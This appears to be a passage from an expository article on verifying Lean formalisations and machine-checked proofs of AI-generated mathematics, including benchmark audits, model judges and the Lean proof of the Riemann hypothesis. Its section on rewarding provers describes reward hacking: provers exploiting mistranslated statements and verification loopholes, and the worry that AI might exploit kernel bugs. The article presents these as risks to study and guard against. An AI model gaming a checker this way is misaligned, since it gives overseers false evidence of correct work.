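Requiring the wrong variable to be nonzero, as in Erdős Problem 480, changes nothing. Requiring both to be nonzero makes the theorem vacuous, which only the test of the hypotheses reveals. The last repair gives the same test results as the correct one, although it excludes every negative divisor. Someone has to check the original text to find that omission.

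This limit is severe in practice. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran automatic tests on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness. The tests flagged 47 for having a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Two of those were labeled faithful, but both are false at n = 0, so the labels seem to be wrong. Yet the tests found only about 5% of the unfaithful statements. Also flagging unnecessary hypotheses raised this to 8%, but added eight disagreements with the labels. Most of the unfaithful statements that the tests missed were true and consistent, but did not state the intended result.

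### An audit of five benchmarks

The largest published use of these tests is an audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues of five problem collections that developers use to score AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems, counting repeats.

The programs produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 for possible division by zero, 796 for natural-number subtraction that might stop at 0, 540 for functions such as roots and logarithms whose inputs might be outside their domain, and 538 for whole-number division that might round. Nobody has checked all the warnings by hand, and because some are duplicates, the totals are not an error rate.

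The audit has a machine-checkable certificate for each of 398 findings. Half, 199, come from ProverBench files that declare a claim as an axiom. This is a serious defect in a benchmark, because a prover can "solve" the problem by citing the axiom, but it doesn't mean the claim is a bad translation. Another 79 are counterexamples.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand to see how many were justified. The condition was missing in 42 cases, and in the other 13 it was present in a form the program had not recognised. They then asked language models to sort the warnings, and the best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right 83.3% of the time. Calling every warning justified would have been right for 42 of the 55, or 76%, so the gain was modest. A statement with a missing condition is also not always wrong, so even a perfect sorter would leave some harmless cases. Filtering still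 saved work, because it cut one batch of 427 ProverBench warnings to 277 and kept all the ones known to be justified.

They also had models look for errors of meaning, which the programs cannot detect. They chose 92 problems whose errors were already known from earlier corrections and reports, and asked the models about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning found 91% of the errors (recall of 0.91), but only 24% of its alarms were right (precision of 0.24). Someone who used it to choose what to read would miss few errors but would spend about three quarters of the time on false alarms.

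Defective formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems whose formal statements were provably defective and corrected them by hand. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals, which were impossible to prove. After correction, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two. Repairing ProofNet lowered the provers' scores, because many of its faulty statements had been too easy. These effects can offset each other, so an overall score could look about right even if many of the formal statements were wrong.

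### Testing a new definition

When a statement depends on a new definition, its writer can prove small theorems about the definition that are already known to be true. These sanity theorems work like test cases for a program. Proving that 0 is a period of every string would have exposed the faulty competition problem. Similarly, the theorem ζ(1) ≠ 0 settled the doubt about the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

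Tests can also expose a wrong choice of branch. If a translator uses the principal logarithm to count how often a closed path goes around zero, an attempt to prove that one trip around the unit circle counts as 1 will fail.

A wrong definition can satisfy every sanity theorem used to test it. Che and colleagues use a function that moves a number x into the interval from lo to hi, defined as max(lo, min(hi, x)). In one of their test theorems, the result never exceeds hi when lo ≤ hi. All the theorems also hold for the definition min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two definitions differ only when lo is greater than hi, where there is no interval. For lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the first returns 5 and the second returns 0.

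Proving what a definition returns on inputs that ordinary mathematics excludes helps readers judge whether those values affect the main theorem, even though the values are neither right nor wrong by the usual standard.

### Translating the statement back into prose

The back-translation filter, which misses the rounding in the sum of 1/k², has stricter versions. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), the back-translating model receives only the Lean code, so it cannot copy the textbook's meaning. A second model then checks whether the back-translation and the textbook statement imply each other. If it finds that they do, the formal statement counts as faithful. If it finds only that the back-translation implies the textbook statement, the formal statement is stronger than the text, which is acceptable. If it finds that the back-translation does not imply the textbook statement, the formal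 statement normally fails.

The procedure works well for a wrong quantifier or a missing part of the conclusion. It still misses junk values, since `num_zero` is translated as "if a/b is zero, then a is zero". Mei and Douglas ask the translator to list every variable's type and every constraint separately. This should help, because a reader may notice that no line excludes b = 0.

Models seem to do better when they see both versions directly. *claimcheck* (2026) cites an experiment that used the same language model to compare the two methods on model-written Lean statements. Back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85, where F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

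In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model also formalises the back-translation, and a program checks whether the new formal statement is equivalent to the original one. This check would detect a mismatch if the first version of the sum of 1/k² used natural-number division and the second used real numbers. But if both versions of a statement about a/b leave out the condition b ≠ 0, they agree and the check misses the error.

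If a problem already has a trusted formal version, a program can check a new version by trying to prove each from the other. *Beyond Compilation* describes a method, BEq, that does this with a limited proof search. The limit is necessary because any two true theorems imply each other, so an unlimited prover would eventually prove them all equivalent. Newly translated research problems seldom have a trusted version to compare with.

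### Language models as judges

Many pipelines rely on a model to compare the text with the Lean statement. The table gives two error rates for several such models. The first rate matters more when an AI system claims to have solved a problem.

| Judge | Test statements | Unfaithful ones accepted | Faithful ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | Mostly planted errors | 16% | About 18% |
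| FormalRx-8B | ConsistencyCheck | 35% | About 27% |
| Best CriticLean model | 500 pairs | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same 500 pairs | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ProofNet | 73.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | miniF2F | 9.8% | 5.3% |

Wang and colleagues trained FormalRx-8B on their planted errors. (The rates at which it rejects faithful statements follow from its published accuracy, precision and recall.) Its F1 on their test is 0.88, only slightly above the 0.86 that a judge would score by rejecting everything, because about three quarters of the test statements are unfaithful. On real translation errors, its F1 fell to 0.60 on the ConsistencyCheck collection and 0.50 on another, EPLA. GPT-5-mini, without special training, scored 0.74 on ConsistencyCheck.

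The model is more useful for explaining an error than for detecting one. On the planted errors, it scored an F1 of 0.71 for naming the error type, located the faulty code 75% of the time and produced a correct repair 73% of the time.

The *CriticLean* test has equal numbers of right and wrong pairs, which makes its accuracy figures easier to interpret. The best of the trained critics scored 87.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.2%. But 50 of the 250 wrong statements do not compile. The trained critic accepted 36 wrong statements, and if it rejected all 50 that do not compile, it missed 18% of the 200 errors that Lean would have let through.

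The last two rows come from *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026), which divides the judging into smaller questions. The figures are for the judge that compares each formal statement with its source sentence. On ProofNet, it agreed with human annotators 90.5% of the time but missed nearly three quarters of the unfaithful statements. Agreement could still be high because most of the statements were faithful. Reporting only a judge's overall agreement can therefore hide this kind of failure.

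Each retry gives a judge another chance to accept a wrong statement. The *CriticLean* pipeline allows up to 200 attempts per problem. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6% passed on the first attempt and 52.8% within 200. If a translator always got a problem wrong, and the judge accepted each wrong version with probability 14.4%, independently of the others, there would be a 79% chance that it accepted one within ten attempts. Real misses are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but a judge's error rate on single statements is a poor guide to the quality of the statements it accepts after repeated attempts.

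Combining tests reduces the risk of accepting a wrong statement but raises more false alarms. Mei and Douglas flag a statement if it fails any of four checks: a model judge, back-translation, the numerical check or the vacuity check. Among the *Beyond Compilation* statements that passed, 1.9% were labelled wrong, against 4.4% with GPT-5.5 as the only judge. The combination flagged 38.4% of the statements labelled correct, against 11.4% for GPT-5.5 alone. On Mei and Douglas's own collection of special-function formulas, the share of accepted statements that were wrong fell from 15.7% to 4.8%.

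### Judges that share the translator's blind spots

Two judges that each miss a tenth of the errors will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still a tenth if they miss the same ones. A new judge's value therefore depends on how many errors it catches that the existing checks miss.

Xu and colleagues express this as a bound. Suppose the existing checks approve a wrong translation for a fraction w of the problems, and a new check would miss a fraction m of those. For the same sequence of translations, at least m·w of the problems still end with an approved wrong translation even with the new check. In their experiments, a second judge that looked for claims the translation had left out also missed 92% of the unfaithful translations that the statement judge had missed, so its m was close to 1.

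A judge model from another company is not necessarily more independent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the translations in this study and also judged the finished ones. It missed 72.1% of the unfaithful ones on ProofNet and 2.1% on miniF2F. GPT-5.4-mini, from OpenAI, missed 73.3% and 9.8%. One model judged whole translations and the other judged single statements, so the comparison is rough. Still, the miss rate varied far more between benchmarks than between models.

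Judges probably miss hidden conditions because of the notation. A model trained on ordinary mathematics reads a/b as ordinary division, and so do people. A person had labelled the two statements that are false at n = 0 as faithful. A judge that reads a/b this way will approve a translation based on the same reading, whichever model produced it.

Proofs and counterexamples can correct a model judge's verdict on whether a formal statement is faithful. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, provers had proved two different answers for each of 225 statements. Two model judges both called 17 of these statements faithful, but changed their verdicts on all 17 when told about the two proofs and asked to explain them. Che and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they let counterexamples and contradictions overrule a model judge. This changed seven of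 nearly 1,500 verdicts, all apparently for the better.

A model that shares the translator's blind spots can still serve as a first filter because it catches many wrong quantifiers and dropped conclusions. But its approval is almost no evidence that a/b has a guard against b = 0, and a program can check for that guard directly.

### Expert reading

An expert can read the Lean statement before the original text so that the text doesn't influence their reading, which is also why a back-translator should not see the textbook. The expert writes down the type of each variable, finds the smallest values it can take and works out what the statement claims there. They then read every definition the statement uses, and the definitions those depend on. They also look for each Lean hypothesis in the text and for each of the text's assumptions in the Lean statement.

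Expert review is the only test that can catch every kind of error, but experts miss some errors. Wang and colleagues' experts were 86.2% accurate when they checked and classified planted errors. Mei and Douglas's reviewers found defects in 61 of the *Beyond Compilation* statements labelled correct, 18 of them in the translation and 43 in the source. They also reviewed alarms from RLM25, a collection of 617 statements from research-level formalisation projects, and found 205 defects, 184 of them mismatches between the text and the Lean code.

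An expert's approval can also go out of date. If somebody swaps max and min in the interval function above, every theorem about it keeps its wording and the proofs still compile, but the theorems now concern a different function. Che and colleagues built a tool that records the exact definitions behind each approved statement and flags the statement for a new review when one of them changes. They tested it on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files, as if an expert had approved all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions. The tool flagged 118 theorems, including 78 that a comparison of wording alone would have missed.

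## Requiring machine-checked proofs from AI systems

The tests described so far examine a formal statement after someone has written it. A stricter policy is to require a formal proof from the start. Developers do this in training when they reward an AI system only for proofs that Lean accepts. Mathematicians can do it by requiring a formal proof before they believe an AI-generated result.

### Accepted proofs as a reward

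A prover is an AI model that writes formal proofs. Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each theorem, a program gives every attempt a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can simply be 1 if the proof assistant Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't.

A common method compares each reward with the average for the same theorem. If Lean accepts one of eight attempts, the average is 1/8. The accepted attempt is 7/8 above average, so training reinforces it, while the other seven are each 1/8 below and become a little less likely. If Lean rejects all eight, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

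A hidden division by zero in a proof step costs the whole reward. In the false proof that 2 = 1, every line was correct except for the missing proof that a − b ≠ 0, and that one gap is enough for a score of 0. (The reward program has to treat a leftover `sorry` as a failure, since Lean itself only warns about it.)

Rewarding correct final answers is less strict than requiring machine-checked proofs. Suppose an exercise asks for the sum of the solutions of x² = x. A model that divides by x finds only x = 1 and answers 1, the same answer as a model that factors and finds both 0 and 1. A program that marks only the answer rewards both models, so it reinforces the invalid division whenever the final answer is still correct. Lean would reject the step from x² = x to x = 1 regardless of the final answer.

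But a prover can also be rewarded for proving the wrong theorem. The earlier example `over_rationals` requires a rational x with (x² − 2)/(x − 1) = 0. Attempts to find a rational root of x² − 2 all fail, while an attempt that tries x = 1 earns the full reward. Training on many such statements would teach a prover to try values that make a divisor zero before working on the numerator. This is a legitimate way to prove a Lean theorem, but it teaches nothing about the mathematics in the exercise.

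The problem gets worse if the same model writes the formal statement. A model rewarded only for getting its proof accepted would do best to translate the sum of 1/k² with natural-number division, which reduces the exercise to 0 < 1. To avoid this, someone else has to settle the formal statement first, or the translation has to be rewarded independently of the proof.

### Cleaning the training statements

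Developers of recent AI systems deal with mistranslated statements in several ways. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for disproofs as well as proofs, so it can still learn from a false translation such as `num_zero`. Goedel-Prover's developers had a language model judge whether each translation was faithful and dropped those that failed. The 2025 CriticLean pipeline retries rejected translations, and FormalRx, from 2026, also proposes repairs.

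None of these methods reliably removes statements that an unguarded division has made too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest filtering existing collections with tools like their warning programs. False alarms matter less in training than in a benchmark, because a developer with a million statements can discard some good ones and still have enough.

The program that rewards proofs during training also needs care. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover released in 2025, produced at least three proofs that were accepted although Lean had not fully checked them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That is a strong generalisation from a few proofs, but a prover can learn to exploit loopholes without any intention to cheat. If an unchecked proof earns a reward by accident, training makes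 similar proofs more likely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using an up-to-date version of Lean, inspecting the axioms behind each proof and applying the strictest available check during training as well as in the final evaluation.

### Buzzard's four questions

Someone who reads that Lean has checked an AI-generated proof has to decide how much to believe. Kevin Buzzard wrote a guide to this on his blog, Xena, on November 12, 2026, in response to two opposite reactions to OpenAI's October release. Some people thought any paper with Lean code must be correct. Others pointed out that Lean once had a kernel bug and that AI systems cheat for rewards, and concluded that the code showed very little.

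His answer was a set of four questions, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, also lists:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Code that compiles may not prove the statement it appears to prove, because a large submission contains its own definitions, and they can change what the main theorem means. The number called `large` that was only 38 is a harmless example. A reader who checks the wording of a theorem in one file also needs to know that its terms have the same definitions in the finished proof.

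Lean's developers provide a tool for this called `comparator`. The user writes a short challenge file, which contains the trusted statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, it can be as short as this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, so `RiemannHypothesis` has Mathlib's definition. The user also lists the axioms the proof may use. `comparator` then checks that the submission proves a theorem with the same name and statement, that every definition the statement depends on is the same, and that the proof uses no other axioms. Finally, it has one or more kernels check the proof.

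According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the check marks that appear beside a theorem in the editor are enough for everyday work. It recommends `comparator` for proofs that might be misleading, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The theorem `over_rationals` would still pass, because `comparator` cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem.

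### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The most prominent test of Buzzard's questions came eight days after his post, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. It had no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, using Buzzard's questions as their criteria.

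Specialists had mostly settled whether the formal statement matched the informal one before the proof existed. Mathlib already contained the statement, and people expert in both Lean and number theory had examined it carefully, including the unusual value of the zeta function at 1. A reader who knows what the zeta function is can check the wording in a few minutes.

The submission also proves four other theorems, including a generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. Sutherland (2026) writes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this generalised hypothesis covers only Dirichlet L-functions, not Dedekind zeta functions. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a page that gives all five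 formal statements and explains why they have the intended meaning.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of the release. Rubinstein did the same on servers at the University of Waterloo. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and all had obtained the same exported proof.

**Proving that statement.** Members of the community put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, like the challenge file above. Two independently written tools, `comparator` and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. The exported challenge, including everything its five statements depend on, contains 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like), compared with nearly 1.5 million in the proof. Sutherland compared the submission's 8,322 Mathlib files with the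 official ones and found them identical byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition there.

The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can choose an element of any type that has at least one.
- `Quot.sound`: if one sorts objects into classes by some relation, related objects belong to the same class.

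Most of Mathlib depends on the same three axioms. A leftover `sorry` or a use of `native_decide` would have added an entry to the list. Extra axioms aren't always wrong, since an author might assume a published theorem that is too hard to formalise. But Rute (2025) estimated in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Five checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have correctness proofs of their own. So many checkers were used because of bugs in Lean's kernel a few months earlier.

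### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

A soundness bug in a kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement. For years people found very few in Lean. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding software bugs, and a short burst of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other programs that check Lean proofs, and other proof assistants.

These discoveries raised the worry that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an AI agent try this without being told to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. This suggests that in practice a kernel bug is a less likely source of a wrong AI result than a badly translated statement. It doesn't contradict what Ammanamanchi and colleagues say about training, where a system can be rewarded for exploiting a loophole by accident.

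One defence is to export the proof and run several checkers on it, each written by different people, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. The export is a plain data file, and checking it doesn't run any of the submission's code, so hidden code cannot interfere. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean began in October to include four additional kernels and a command that reruns a whole project through all of them. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

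Independent checkers could still share a mistake about Lean's logic. A verified checker addresses this, because it comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In July, Breitner and Claude began a less ambitious program that justified each step of each check separately in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Breitner then turned to con-leche, which has a single correctness proof that covers every check it makes. Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof under his supervision.

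The correctness proof interprets each type and each statement as a set, and a proof of a statement as a member of that statement's set. A false statement such as 1 = 0 corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 1 = 0, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel also checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let an error through. And con-leche is a Lean program, so a fault in Lean's compiler could make it behave differently from the version in the proof. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the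 translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both languages in the same way.

It is reasonable to rely on set theory here. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite numbers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthened this connection by proving that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if that extended set theory can. The Riemann hypothesis has equivalent forms of this kind, so a sceptic who accepts the extended set theory has no reason to doubt Lean's logic in this case.

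The table shows what the checkers reported about the Riemann hypothesis proof.

| Checker | Written in | Correctness proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | No | Accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | No | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Not yet published | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five files |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
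| con-ron | Rust | Yes | Accepted |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron shipped with the latest Lean release declined to check the proof because it used a kind of type they did not support. A newer version of con-leche handled it the same day. Declining is the safe way for a checker to fail, though it means a valid proof may have to wait for a checker that supports it.

Claude wrote much of both the proof and con-leche, but a mistake common to both would not have been enough to get a false proof accepted. Con-leche's correctness proof had to pass the official kernel, and nanoda, which Breitner had been recommending as an outside check before he started on con-leche, accepted the Riemann proof separately.

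### When the result needs new definitions

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case. When Rute asked for standards in December 2025, Timothy Chow answered that certifying a famous conjecture is much easier than certifying some lemma in a preprint. He said an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of the lemma matched the written one, even with an honest and helpful author, and suggested leaving that problem aside for now. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer named the Riemann hypothesis as a statement that people had probably scrutinised enough.

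The statement's age helped, as did its length. It was in Mathlib long before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. If an AI system writes the definitions and the proof together, the proof may succeed because of a mistake in a definition. The theorem was also famous, so dozens of people spent a day checking it, which is far more attention than an ordinary result gets.

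If a theorem involves objects that Mathlib doesn't define, the challenge file has to define them. `comparator` can confirm only that the submission uses the same definitions. If a definition divides by a quantity that may be zero, both files contain the same junk value and the comparison succeeds. A person therefore has to read the definitions or test them with sanity theorems, which is a big job for a result like the classification of finite simple groups.

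Putting more definitions into Mathlib would shorten this work, because reviewers there examine each definition once and everyone can then use it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relied on over 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib. Yaël Dillies said in Rute's discussion that Google DeepMind was, more or less, funding work to improve this material and move it into Mathlib.

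Authors are in a better position than referees because they already know what their theorems mean. Taylor, who describes himself as probably the worst student in a Lean course he attended in 2025, reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check the formal versions of his own papers with confidence. In February 2026 one of his co-authors suggested having AI models write the Lean code, and within a month they had formalised two joint papers. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same. This is encouraging, but Taylor reports his own confidence rather than the number of errors an outside expert would find.

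The small website Artificial Wasteland had published 26 Lean files to support mathematical claims on its pages. In *The Footprint Moved*, the site's owners applied Buzzard's four questions to their own work. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

### What the requirement costs

The most obvious drawback of requiring machine-checked proofs is the results it would exclude. A journal that insisted on a complete Lean proof would have rejected the solutions to 58% of the problems in OpenAI's October release, presumably including many correct results. Some of the remaining solutions would still need checking. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the papers with Lean code. He had no reason to think that any would fail, and nothing prevented people from doing the checks.

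The computing power required is less than 17 million lines might suggest, but still more than many readers have. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 62 GB. Running `comparator` on it takes about 100 GB of memory, and running con-leche takes about 50 GB. Compiling the source code is harder. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

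Projects keep growing, too. De Moura mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Hales quotes Jared Lichtman, the founder of another project, asking people to imagine the next trillion. Current external checkers cannot handle projects this large. De Moura's team is working on a more compact export format and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

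The strongest warning against formalising as much as possible comes from seven specialists who have spent years formalising mathematics. Their post, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), supports the long-term goal but argues that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Its main example is a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions. In February the company Math, Inc. finished the formalisation first, with an AI-generated proof. The project's members tried to clean up the code but found it wasn't worth the trouble, so they discarded it and did the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI. The post concludes that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all".

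That conclusion makes sense for theorems that nobody doubts, where a formal version is useful mainly for others to build on. A new AI-generated theorem may be false, so even ugly code that nobody will reuse can be valuable for checking whether it is true. Avigad and colleagues accept this for the Navier–Stokes result. They find its written proof mostly incomprehensible but consider the result almost certainly correct because of its Lean proof. Their concern about quality matters most for the definitions in a theorem statement, which people still have to read.

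A formal proof can also leave mathematicians with very little to read. Within two days of the Riemann hypothesis proof appearing, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to it. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright, and lists what it takes from the Lean code. On November 25 he linked to a check of a shortened proof. A full explanation will probably take much longer than formal acceptance, which took a day.

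Formalising part of a paper is often a sensible compromise. Taylor says that a paper of over 100 pages on differential equations usually has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. He formalises some of them as "checkpoints" so that he can take more risks with the others. Avigad and colleagues hope that AI systems will write formal proofs as they work and drop a line of reasoning when Lean rejects it. Lean would then catch a bad cancellation within minutes, before anyone had built a long argument on it.

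### AI reviewers for written proofs

Another option is to have AI models review the written proof directly. On the day Alpöge released his Lean code, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, published a draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had studied it for months and given extensive comments, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. Masullo was originally going to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text before an announcement, but Vakil now asked readers to check it quickly and to formalise it.

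The draft was 940 pages long. Torres reports that Vakil added a note to his post about eight hours later. Several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the proof using different AI models.

The note did not by itself refute the proof, because a reported problem may turn out to be a gap that the author can fill. But the speed is remarkable. Formalizing 940 pages of new number theory would have taken far more computing and required definitions that Mathlib lacks. The AI models could start with the PDF, without anyone first agreeing on a formal statement.

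Hidden conditions are easier to check in ordinary prose than in Lean statements. A judge that reads Lean's division as ordinary division may miss a/0, but division in a written proof does have its ordinary meaning, so a reviewer can ask directly whether the divisor can be zero. Similarly, a reviewer can ask whether an argument about logarithms needs a continuous branch without knowing which branch `Complex.log` returns. Current models are probably good at this, but nobody appears to have measured how often they find such errors in research papers or how often they raise false alarms.

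AI review and formal proof are therefore good for different things. When a model reports an error, a mathematician can look at the step and decide whether the objection is right. A report of no errors is much less informative, because the model may have missed one. A kernel's acceptance doesn't have this weakness for the statement it checks. Review by several models is a quick first test for the many AI-generated results that have no Lean code, and it can also compare an article with its Lean proof where both exist. A journal could reasonably require such a review for every submission, and require a formal proof only for results that are too long to referee or that other work will depend on.
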